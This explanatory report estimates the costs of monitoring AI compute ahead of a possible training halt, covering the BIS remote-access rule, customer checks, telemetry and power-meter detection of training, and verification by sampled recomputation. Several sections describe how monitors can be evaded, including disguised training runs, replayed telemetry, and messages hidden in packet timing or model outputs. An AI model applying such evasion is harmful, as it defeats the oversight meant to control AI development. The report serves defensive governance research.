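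It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed it, as would four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells the B300. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold.

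The threshold is also low enough to be useful for enforcing a halt. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 758 H100s running at full speed would need around 150 days to perform 10^25 operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as an example limit for a training run. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would need just over a year. An authority that knew every customer above the threshold would know nearly everyone who could reach that limit within a year using one provider's chips, although a customer could still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected providers.

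The rule closes the simplest version of that loophole. It combines the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system, whether linked physically or digitally. Suppose a game studio with a parent company in Shenzhen rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka from the same provider. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but if they are linked, the total is 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the chips need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. That could simplify the paperwork, but it would make it harder to serve customers at one site with idle chips at another.

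It is less clear whether to count unrelated customers separately or together. Katten recommends tracking compute for each customer group. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which could mean adding them all together. Under that reading, a provider with 20 small Chinese customers would have to monitor their combined use, even if none came near the threshold alone.

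### Who has to ask whom

Much of the new work falls on companies that never deal with the people renting the chips. The National Law Review describes this work as due diligence that "runs two layers deep". For example, a server maker that wants to ship GPUs to a data center in Japan is expected to collect information about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The server maker must also be able to give that information to BIS.

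BIS also counts compute that a data center provides to a customer outside the restricted countries if that customer is training models for a restricted-country company or supplying models to one. Holland & Knight concludes that this increases the diligence required. A chip seller might have to rely on a software company in Jakarta to describe its clients truthfully to a reseller, which passes the information to the data center, which passes it to the seller. If five suppliers sell to the same data center, all five may ask for the same information. A shared certificate from an independent auditor could save much of this work, if BIS accepted it.

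Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the rule, if a data center won't or can't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before shipping. A tenant that refuses to explain its ownership can therefore stop the data center from buying chips without a license. This gives data centers a strong reason to press their customers for answers, even if BIS inspects no one. But the rule also penalizes data centers that have promised their customers confidentiality, or whose national law prevents them from sharing customer details, just as it does those with something to hide.

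When suppliers ship chips without a license, they must tell the recipient that providing compute above the threshold to restricted-country companies would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This notice costs little because suppliers can use one standard letter for every sale.

The data center's duty lasts longer. If the data center later starts to provide such compute, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. The owner or operator then needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original sale. So besides checking at the time of purchase, operators have to notice when an existing tenant expands or gains a Chinese parent company.

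### The first 90 days and the monthly reports

Data centers that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. Most of the initial cost will fall in this period, because operators have to screen all their customers, trace owners they may never have asked about, and add up capacity across sites. They have to do most of this before the comment period closes, so BIS could change some definitions after companies have paid to comply with them.

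BIS must also review applications under the data-center control case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply. BIS is short of staff, and if it falls behind, an honest provider could lose a customer while it waits. The delay might cost that provider more than all of its KYC checks.

Monthly reports are a separate and narrower duty. The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely smuggling routes. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. According to a second analysis in the National Law Review (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due by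 the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that sells on the last day of a month may have only one day to file.

Most of these details already appear in an exporter's sales records, so software could produce much of the report once it is set up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has warned that its filing instructions may change, which would mean setting up the software again. The reports describe shipments, though, and do not give BIS a monthly list of who is renting the chips.

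Another exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. It applies only if a customer uses the compute exclusively for this purpose and the supplier reports the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this by giving such operators only 90 days before they need a license. The exemption is also hard to police with KYC alone, because documents showing that a customer is an online retailer don't prove that it never trains a language model on its GPUs.

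### Paying for legal uncertainty

Holland & Knight expects the rule to create "a significant new compliance burden" for companies from chip designers to cloud providers. Law firms profit from complicated rules, but several features of this rule seem likely to require expensive legal advice.

BIS previously told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. It now says that a 2023 control already applied where a restricted-country company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of its computing capacity. Companies that read the control differently may have broken it for three years, and BIS encourages them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company in this position has to pay lawyers to help it decide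 whether to report conduct it believed was legal.

WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it regulate remote access to chips, but Congress has not passed it. The uncertainty is greater because BIS's announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court struck down part of the rule, companies would have spent money on checks that no law required. Clearer legislation would reduce that risk without making the checks any less thorough.

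The rule addresses one of the complaints about the 2024 proposal. It applies wherever the chips are, so a customer cannot avoid the checks by moving from an American cloud to a European one that uses the same hardware. The customer would need a data center that used chips outside American control, such as Huawei's, or was willing to break the law. Cloud providers therefore have less reason to fear losing business to each other, but the rule gives Nvidia more reason to worry about competition from Chinese chipmakers.

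### How much of this would help with a halt

The November rule produces some of the information about users that a halt would require, but leaves it scattered. Suppliers hold records about data centers, data centers hold records about tenants, and BIS sees these records when it asks for them or when someone applies for a license. Nobody compiles them into a list that would show if one customer were renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers.

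Like the Chip Security Act, the rule does not cover chips inside the United States. The National Law Review notes that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, so renting them out does not trigger the new control, even if the tenant is Chinese. The 2024 proposal would have identified foreign customers of American clouds. Neither measure would have let the government identify which American companies rent large clusters in the United States.

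Extending the checks to data centers in the United States might cost less than building a system from scratch. The November rule has no general exception for foreign data centers that American companies run, so a large American cloud provider already needs staff and procedures for its sites abroad, and it could use them at home too. A neocloud with sites only in the United States would have to hire the staff and set up the procedures, but if the duty began at 758 H100s, it would need to check only customers who rented tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The government would also have to pay for a central register, whose records would need legal protection.

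### What banks pay

Banks offer the best evidence of what KYC costs once it is in place. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimated that complying with the main American law against money laundering cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest spent less than 1%. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost, and reporting suspicious and other activity for 28%.

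These figures support the complaint that compliance burdens small firms more, but they also suggest that identity checks are affordable. If a small bank spends 2% of its operating expenses on compliance and 29% of that on identity checks, the checks take up about 0.6% of its operating expenses. The share could be even smaller for a company that rents out AI chips, because it spends so much on hardware and electricity.

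The comparison with banks is imperfect, and most of the differences make cloud checks look cheaper. Nearly every American household has a bank account, but very few organizations rent large clusters. A million H100s could serve at most about 1,300 customers renting 758 each. Banks also have to watch a constant stream of payments for signs of crime, whereas a customer may rent a large cluster for months under one contract. A provider could afford to have a person read every contract above the threshold, which no large bank could do with its payments.

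But each check on a cluster customer is likely to be harder than a typical check at a bank. Most people who open a bank account can prove who they are with a passport or driver's license, while a company that rents 1,000 GPUs may have investors in five countries. Banks also have decades of guidance, specialist software and trained staff. Cloud providers will have to adapt these to questions that banks rarely ask, such as whether a customer is training a model for somebody else.

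KYC can also lead businesses to turn away customers whom the government has not barred. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses, because checking them cost more than they brought in or because a mistake could lead to a large fine. This is known as de-risking. A cloud provider could likewise turn away every customer with a Chinese investor, including those far below the threshold, because that would be simpler than tracing ownership and counting TPP. Customers who had done nothing wrong would then have fewer places to rent chips.

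The number of customers to check may not stay small either. If the threshold had to fall as algorithms improved, 758 H100s would become about 250 after one year and nine after four, even at Barnett's low figure of a threefold drop in the hardware needed each year. Nine H100s fit in two ordinary servers. A KYC duty at that level would reach universities, hospitals and small startups, and the $4,000 check, which is a trivial expense for a large cluster, would add about 7% to the yearly cost of the chips.

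## What does it cost to check what AI chips are doing?

A customer can tell its cloud provider that it will use 1,000 chips to run a shopping chatbot, then train a new model on them instead. A know-your-customer check would not reveal the change, because it relies on what the customer says. To find out, someone has to observe the chips while they run. The cheaper method is workload classification, which uses telemetry to guess what kind of job is running. Workload verification is more demanding and tests whether the operator's account of its jobs is true.

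### How training looks from the outside

A training run repeats three phases. The forward pass runs a batch of data through the model, the backward pass calculates how to change each weight, and the optimizer update makes the changes. Serving a model requires only the forward pass. Since the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, training takes about three times as much computation as serving for the same amount of text.

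In a large training run, the chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power draw is more erratic when the chips are serving a model, because it follows users' requests.

Three studies from 2026 looked for these signs in different places. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, which report things like power draw, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second did not measurably slow the jobs. Closer monitoring can slow jobs far more. The paper cites a rival method that relies on a profiler, a tool for debugging programs, and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

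Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. The optimizer update was the easiest phase to recognize, because it causes a brief dip in power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied measurement much farther from the chips, using a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. That meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

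| Study | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 jobs run for the study on nine GPU models | 98.2% correct at telling training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one GPU | 97% correct at separating training, serving and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | Detects at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms |

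None of this data came from customers' ordinary work in a commercial data center. Rahman and Tajdari used cloud GPUs for seven of their nine models, but they ran their own jobs on them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw because, they say, facility-scale measurements are proprietary. They based the training part on published measurements but had to design the serving part themselves, and they have not checked it against real readings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes an older dataset from a real shared cluster that includes more than 17,000 GPU records, but its labelled jobs covered only ten neural-network models. Similar records from a large commercial site would test these methods much better.

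An operator could also disguise its training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with serving or padding it with idle time. Their classifier recognized most of them, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how the previous version worked.

However, disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computing. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best one that Kimpson and colleagues found varies the amount of work in each training step, which makes the run's rhythm less regular. It escaped detection for a full day in 13% of simulated runs, but a small real training run that used it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that holds for frontier models, hiding a run would nearly double the computing it needs.

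A more basic weakness of the built-in counters is that the operator controls the software that reads them. A dishonest operator could replay readings from an innocent job, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant hardware that still has to be developed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals in a chip's timing and memory that would remain useful even if nobody could trust the chip or its host computer. An external meter avoids the problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

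### What a false alarm costs

Training is legal in peacetime, so detecting it does not reveal a violation. A false alarm occurs when the monitor wrongly indicates training at a site that is only serving models or running simulations, as it declared. The operator then has to explain the reading.

None of the three studies estimates the cost of answering a false alarm. A power meter with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute windows in a day. If an engineer at $100 an hour needs two hours to find the job records and respond to each alarm, answering them all would cost about $210,000 a year per site.

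The system could instead combine the evidence from many windows before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues also tested this method, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run. At that rate, a site would have to answer a false alarm about every two years, at an average cost of about $100 a year.

Combining readings matters even more for the built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%, measured mostly on 30-second windows. At that rate, a chip that served models all day would produce about 88 false readings, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000.

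But combining readings helps only if the errors are fairly random, and some harmless activity consistently resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues say this could include non-AI programs with a similar cycle, large batches of requests that a model processes together, and a chip's power management. A weather center whose simulation repeated a step about once a second might trigger the alarm every day. The monitor could keep a list of known harmless signals for each site, but an operator who knew the list could hide a training run among them.

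The cost of a false alarm depends more on how officials respond than on the time spent explaining it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs $300 million at $30,000 each, or about $6,850 an hour spread over five years. A false alarm that leads to a phone call costs $200, but if an official idles the cluster for a day, it wastes about $164,000 of hardware time, plus whatever the customers lose. An official would rarely have a reason to do that in peacetime, but would be much more tempted to during a halt.

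An authority would also have trouble judging the size of a training run from a power meter. If a halt banned only large runs, the meter would register the permitted small ones too, so the authority would need to check the jobs directly.

### How an operator could prove what it ran

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations independently. Several of them rely on comparing an operator's declarations with other evidence. A full check would have five steps:

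1. **Declaration.** The operator records each job, including the program, the model, the data and the chips it used.
2. **Commitment.** A device computes a hash of the job's inputs and outputs and gives it to the inspecting authority. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any later change to the data would produce a different hash, so the operator cannot quietly rewrite its records.
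3. **Sampling.** The authority picks some of the records at random. The operator does not know in advance which ones it will pick.
4. **Recomputation.** The operator hands over the original data for those records, and a separate cluster that both sides trust runs the work again. This could expose code and customer data, so the cluster has to be secure.
5. **Investigation.** If the results don't match, the authority asks for an explanation. It can then investigate further or demand closer monitoring.

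These steps show whether the declared jobs are genuine, but an operator could leave a job out. The authority therefore also needs compute accounting, which means adding up the declared work and comparing the total with what the cluster could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes the aim as showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Power meters can also help, since a cluster that uses much more electricity than its declared jobs require may be running something else.

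### How much work to recompute

Recomputing a small sample of the records can be enough to find false ones, which limits the cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share *p* of the records is false and the authority checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

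Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s serves models for 30 days, and the operator keeps one record for each hour that each eight-chip server works. With 1,250 servers and 720 hours, that makes 900,000 records.

| Share recomputed | Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Computing time, in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 60% | 9% | 720 |
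| 0.1% | 900 | 99.99% | 59% | 7,200 |
| 0.3% | 2,700 | Over 99.99% | 93% | 21,600 |
| 1% | 9,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 72,000 |

Recomputing 1% of the records would occupy 100 chips for the month and cost about $49,000 at the hardware price used above. Recomputing 0.1% would cost about $4,900 and would almost certainly expose an operator that had falsified 1% of its records.

The chance of detecting misreporting depends on the number of records checked, not on the size of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1%. A larger cluster can therefore recompute a smaller share of its work.

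A very large training run would be even easier to catch. Performing 10^25 operations in 30 days would take about 3,900 of the cluster's 10,000 chips, even if they ran at full speed. If the operator disguised the run as serving, about 39% of its records would be false, and checking ten would expose it more than 99% of the time. Sampling becomes expensive only when the authority wants to detect much smaller jobs, which it might have to do as algorithms improve.

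The example makes recomputation look easier than it is because it assumes that an accurate record always matches. The same job can give slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order. If one accurate record in 1,000 failed to match, 9,000 checks a month would produce nine false mismatches. If each took an engineer two days to investigate, they would add about $14,400 to the $49,000 cost of computing.

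It also assumes that the trusted cluster has the same kind of chip as the operator. If the authority feared that someone had tampered with the chip's design, it might want to imitate the chip on other hardware. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing time. Checking 0.1% of the records would then take 72 million chip-hours, ten times what the original cluster provided in the month.

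Checking training is harder than checking serving. A server that answers users works largely on its own, so the authority can rerun one hour of its work. In a large training run, the servers constantly exchange results, so the authority would need a record of everything the others sent to one server to rerun its work. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might be able to fake training results, which would require further tests.

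### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the commitment step that would sit on every cable between a data center's clusters and the outside world. Network taps in the gateway would copy all the traffic, and a processor would hash it. The authority would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the original data in case the authority asked for it later.

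The gateway would also try to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of an undeclared job. Data travels in packets, and an operator could hide a message in the packets' headers (the labels used to route and process them) or in their timing. The gateway would overwrite the headers and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fiber, would let each side see what the other's equipment sent. When the gateway needed random numbers, both sides would contribute to them, so neither could use them to hide a message.

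Storage is the largest expense that Cankaya and colleagues estimate. They assume a data center with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Keeping a year of output would take about 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The authority would also need about 200 petabytes for the hashes, which would add roughly €3.6 million at the same price.

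These figures are deliberately based on a very wasteful data format, so more efficient storage could reduce them many times over. But they cover only the drives, not the servers, electricity, backup copies or staff that go with them.

The gateway should slow down operations very little. Holding packets for release on schedule would add a delay of about 10 to 100 milliseconds, which most chatbot users would hardly notice. The chips inside the data center could still communicate with each other at full speed, since the gateway handles only traffic that crosses the boundary.

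Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that commercial equipment already performs the individual tasks at such speeds, but nobody has shown that the whole system works or had security specialists test it by attacking it.

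The biggest gap is in the model's answers, which an operator could alter slightly to encode a hidden message. If the authority accepted small mismatches when recomputing the answers, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of that message. At that rate, a busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs would leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for this, supposedly with little loss of speed.

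Even a perfect gateway would not stop an undeclared training run inside the building. It would make the results harder to get out, but only if the building had no other connection, so somebody would still have to check for hidden cables and radio transmitters. The design also focuses on data centers that serve language models, so the estimates are of little use for a site that runs weather simulations.

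### Cameras and inspectors

Human inspectors can do some of this work now, wherever the operator or its government allows access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who come to count chips could also install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could check, too, that nobody has tampered with a power meter or added a cable that bypasses the gateway.

Cameras cannot show what a chip is computing, so they mostly protect other evidence. Inspectors can learn more if they can examine the operator's code and question its staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, and that even temporary access to code would make it easier to classify workloads. Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. How well these measures would work is uncertain,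 because it depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The main cost would be wages. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $876,000 at $100 an hour. This cost would be about the same whether the building held 1,000 chips or 100,000. Periodic visits would cost far less, but an operator could change what its chips were running between visits.

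### Which costs have a figure

The studies discussed here provide very few measured costs.

| Item | Type of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in telemetry | Measured | No noticeable slowdown; nothing for making the counters tamper-resistant |
| Power meters | None | A technical specification, but no price for installing and guarding them |
| Network taps at the boundary | Estimate | A small team's work for a few months, plus parts, for a demonstration device |
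| Network taps inside clusters | None | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Storage of records | Estimate | €22.5 million in drives for one year at 100,000 GPUs |
| Sealed equipment | None | Suitable enclosures still need to be designed |
| Cameras and inspectors | None | Wages and equipment prices would allow a rough estimate |
| Recomputation | Calculated | Computing time follows from the sample size; the trusted cluster has no price |
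| Slower operation | Measured for telemetry, estimated for the gateway | No noticeable slowdown for telemetry; 10 to 100 milliseconds for the gateway |
| Downtime for retrofits | None | Depends on how long technicians have to disconnect the chips |

Some of the missing figures could be large. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data center, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Taking 10,000 H100s offline for a day to install the equipment would cost about $164,000 in lost hardware time.

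Relying on security features inside the chips would avoid some of this equipment, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of chips are secure enough, and hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. As an illustration, they calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacement is an extreme solution, but its cost shows why equipment that works with existing chips is so attractive.

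### How ready the methods are

MIRI's researchers disagree somewhat about how mature these methods are. Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, gave their highest grade for technological readiness to continuous monitoring of data centers by inspectors or cameras. They gave the same grade to data-center-level controls, a category that includes off switches for chips, limits on the connections between chips, and workload classification from external measurements. But Scher and Thiergart had concluded a few months earlier that classification from measurements such as power draw would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide its training.

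The high grade seems to fit the connection limits better than classification. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text for users but not the updates that a large training run needs to share. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and the authority would not have to guess what each chip was doing. However, it would also prevent legal large-scale training, so it suits a halt better than peacetime.

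For most of the other methods, Scher and Thiergart expected years of research and development. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that operators will probably be able to evade both the features inside chips and the external devices until researchers solve many problems. These include recognizing fake training data, designing tamper-proof enclosures, and checking a declared job against the traffic inside a cluster. The 2026 studies have made progress on classification, but the field is small. Baker is an author of the power-meter study and Kulp is an author of the current-probe study, while Rahman works at MIRI. Researchers with no stake in the proposals have not yet confirmed the results.

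Barnett's claim that preparing for a halt would cost relatively little is plausible for research, power meters and occasional inspections. It can't be checked for standing workload verification, because nobody has finished designing the full system of network taps, sealed equipment and trusted clusters. A small trial would provide better figures fairly cheaply. Cankaya and colleagues say that a demonstration would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one server to check the results, and would represent most of what happens in a full-size data center. Measuring the cost of guarding a large building or interrupting its customers' work would require a trial at a working site.

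## What would the whole bill be for large and small operators?

Nobody has published a total for what standing monitoring would cost an operator, so the best available answer comes from adding up its parts. Some costs stay about the same however many chips an operator has, such as writing a compliance procedure. Others rise with every chip, such as storage for records. Monitoring can also use up computing capacity that the operator would otherwise have sold or used itself. One formula covers all of these:

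yearly cost = *F* + *c* × *N* + *s* × *V*

Here *F* is the fixed compliance cost, *c* is the cost per chip, *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the share of capacity lost, and *V* is the yearly value of the computing (*N* times 8,760 hours times the hourly rent per chip). The formula and the assumptions below are illustrative and don't come from the research literature.

### What an hour of computing is worth

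The rent for an H100 fell until late 2025 and has since recovered. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year contract cost $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. The rent was $2.82 on the firm's broader index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Figures from another data provider, Silicon Data, rose from just under $2 at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 by August, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Customers who want chips at short notice can pay much more. The AI cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

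A rent of $3 per chip-hour is a reasonable middle figure, and $2 is now low. At $2, losing 1% of capacity would cost an operator with 100,000 chips about $17.5 million a year and a neocloud with 1,000 chips about $175,000. At $3, the losses would be $26.3 million and $263,000. These estimates assume that every chip would otherwise be rented out every hour. A cluster that sits idle at night could run some of its checks then for little more than the cost of electricity.

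### Three operators

The low and high assumptions use the costs of tracking chips, checking customers and verifying workloads from the previous three sections.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (*F*) | $50,000: ten customer checks at $4,000 each, plus 100 hours of paperwork | $1 million: an inspector on duty around the clock, plus 1,240 hours of staff time |
| Cost per chip (*c*) | $12.50: a share of a location network that covers a million chips | $500: $125 for a location network that covers only 100,000 chips, about $300 for storage, and the rest for sensors and seals |
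| Capacity lost (*s*) | 0.1%: recomputing one job in 1,000 | 2%: recomputing one job in 100, a day offline to install equipment, and some other interruptions |

The low case is a light system that relies mostly on paperwork and small samples. The high case is closer to full workload verification, but the actual cost could exceed it because several parts of such a system have no price yet. The $75 left for sensors and seals is a guess.

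At $3 per chip-hour, the results are:

| Operator | Yearly value of computing | Low total | High total | Fixed costs as a share of the total | Lost capacity as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | $2.63 billion | $3.9 million (0.15% of value) | $104 million (3.9%) | About 1% | 51–67% |
| Neocloud, 1,000 chips | $26.3 million | $89,000 (0.34%) | $2.0 million (7.7%) | 49–56% | 26–30% |
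| University, 64 chips | $1.68 million | $52,000 (3.1%) | $1.07 million (63%) | 94–95% | 3% |

The largest operator pays by far the most in dollars but the least as a share of what its computing is worth. More than half of its bill is lost capacity, so it would care most about how often checks interrupt its jobs and how much work it has to repeat. The university would hardly notice a 1% slowdown but might need to hire someone to handle the paperwork. Under both sets of assumptions, fixed costs exceed lost capacity for any operator with fewer than about 1,900 chips.

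The neocloud has some of both problems. In the high case it would give up 7.7% of its revenue, while a competitor with 100,000 chips would give up about half that share. This would encourage small providers to merge or sell up. Fewer providers would be easier to monitor, but customers would have fewer places to rent chips.

Giving every operator the same fixed cost is a simplification. A large operator has several buildings and more customers, so it probably has a higher fixed cost, but raising that cost tenfold in the low case, to $500,000, would add less than 0.02% of the value of its computing to the bill. For the university, $50,000 may be too high, since it already knows its own researchers. It would also make no sense to post a permanent inspector in a room with eight servers.

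The high case is also higher than it needs to be for the largest operator, because it treats lost capacity as a flat percentage, while an authority can sample a smaller share of a bigger cluster's records. If each record covers one hour on an eight-chip server, checking 3,200 records a month would take 25,600 chip-hours. That would cost a 100,000-chip operator about $920,000 a year, or 0.035% of the value of its computing, compared with $26.3 million a year for recomputing 1% of everything. Sampling a fixed number of records could therefore cut the operator's high-case bill by about a quarter.

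The university would have to repeat more than half of its work to make 3,200 checks a month, but it needs far fewer. Its 64 chips would take about half a year to perform 10^24 operations, so a forbidden run of that size would fill about half of its records for the year. Checking ten of those records at random would expose the run 99.9% of the time.

### How far down the threshold should go

Exempting small operators from the rules would remove most of their burden, but a draft treaty from MIRI sets an extremely low threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of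 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The university in the example has four times as many.

The number of operators a threshold covers depends on how the world's chips are distributed. Scher and colleagues fit data on AI supercomputers with a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and many are small. They conclude that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips.

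In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), where the exponent *α* determines how quickly that number falls as *x* increases. The table below assumes an exponent of 0.8, 20 clusters with at least 100,000 chips, and none with more than a million, which implies about 13 million chips in total. The training times come from the draft treaty, but these assumptions do not and are illustrative.

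| Threshold (H100s) | Days to perform 10^24 operations | Clusters covered | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 150 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 940 | 84% |
| 100 | 117 | 6,000 | 95% |
| 16 | 731 | 26,000 | 100% |

Moving the threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 would bring in about 25,000 more clusters but only 16% more of the chips. Under the low assumptions, monitoring the 940 largest clusters would cost about $480 million a year, and monitoring the rest would cost another $1.3 billion. The small clusters would account for most of the cost because each would need its own procedures and paperwork.

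The counts are very uncertain. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the lowest threshold would cover only about 2,300 clusters. There would also be fewer owners than clusters, since the biggest companies own several each. To choose a threshold sensibly, a government would first need a decent census of who owns AI chips.

MIRI sets its threshold so low because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In this example, clusters below 1,000 chips would hold about two million chips in total. Most of their thousands of owners have no interest in training a frontier model together, but a government that wanted to cheat could spread a training run across many modest sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out a large run jointly, so even relatively small data centers may need monitoring.

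A threshold that counts each owner separately can also let through many chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* criticizes the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule for setting a per-firm exemption with no country-wide limit. Ten firms in one country could together have received about 17,000 H100s a year without a license.

### The threshold before a halt

MIRI's proposed limit of 16 chips would apply only once a halt has begun. Before the agreement takes effect, Scher and colleagues want authorities to monitor the location of clusters above 1,000 H100s, paying particular attention to those above 10,000. Once it does, authorities would monitor every cluster above 10,000 from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything above 16 within two years.

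The timetable roughly follows the training times in the table. A cluster of *N* H100s takes about 11,700 / *N* days to perform 10^24 operations. If an authority could find every unregistered cluster within *D* days of a halt order, it would need advance knowledge only of clusters with more than 11,700 / *D* chips, because it would find smaller ones before they could finish a forbidden run. The peacetime threshold could be about 1,170 chips if the search took ten days, but would have to fall to about 117 if it took 100 days, which would put about six times as many clusters under standing monitoring.

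A government can therefore spare small operators this burden by getting better at finding them quickly. Sales records from chipmakers and server companies would provide much of the information needed, and Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more. The records would be less reliable for finding a cluster of 100 chips that has changed owners twice.

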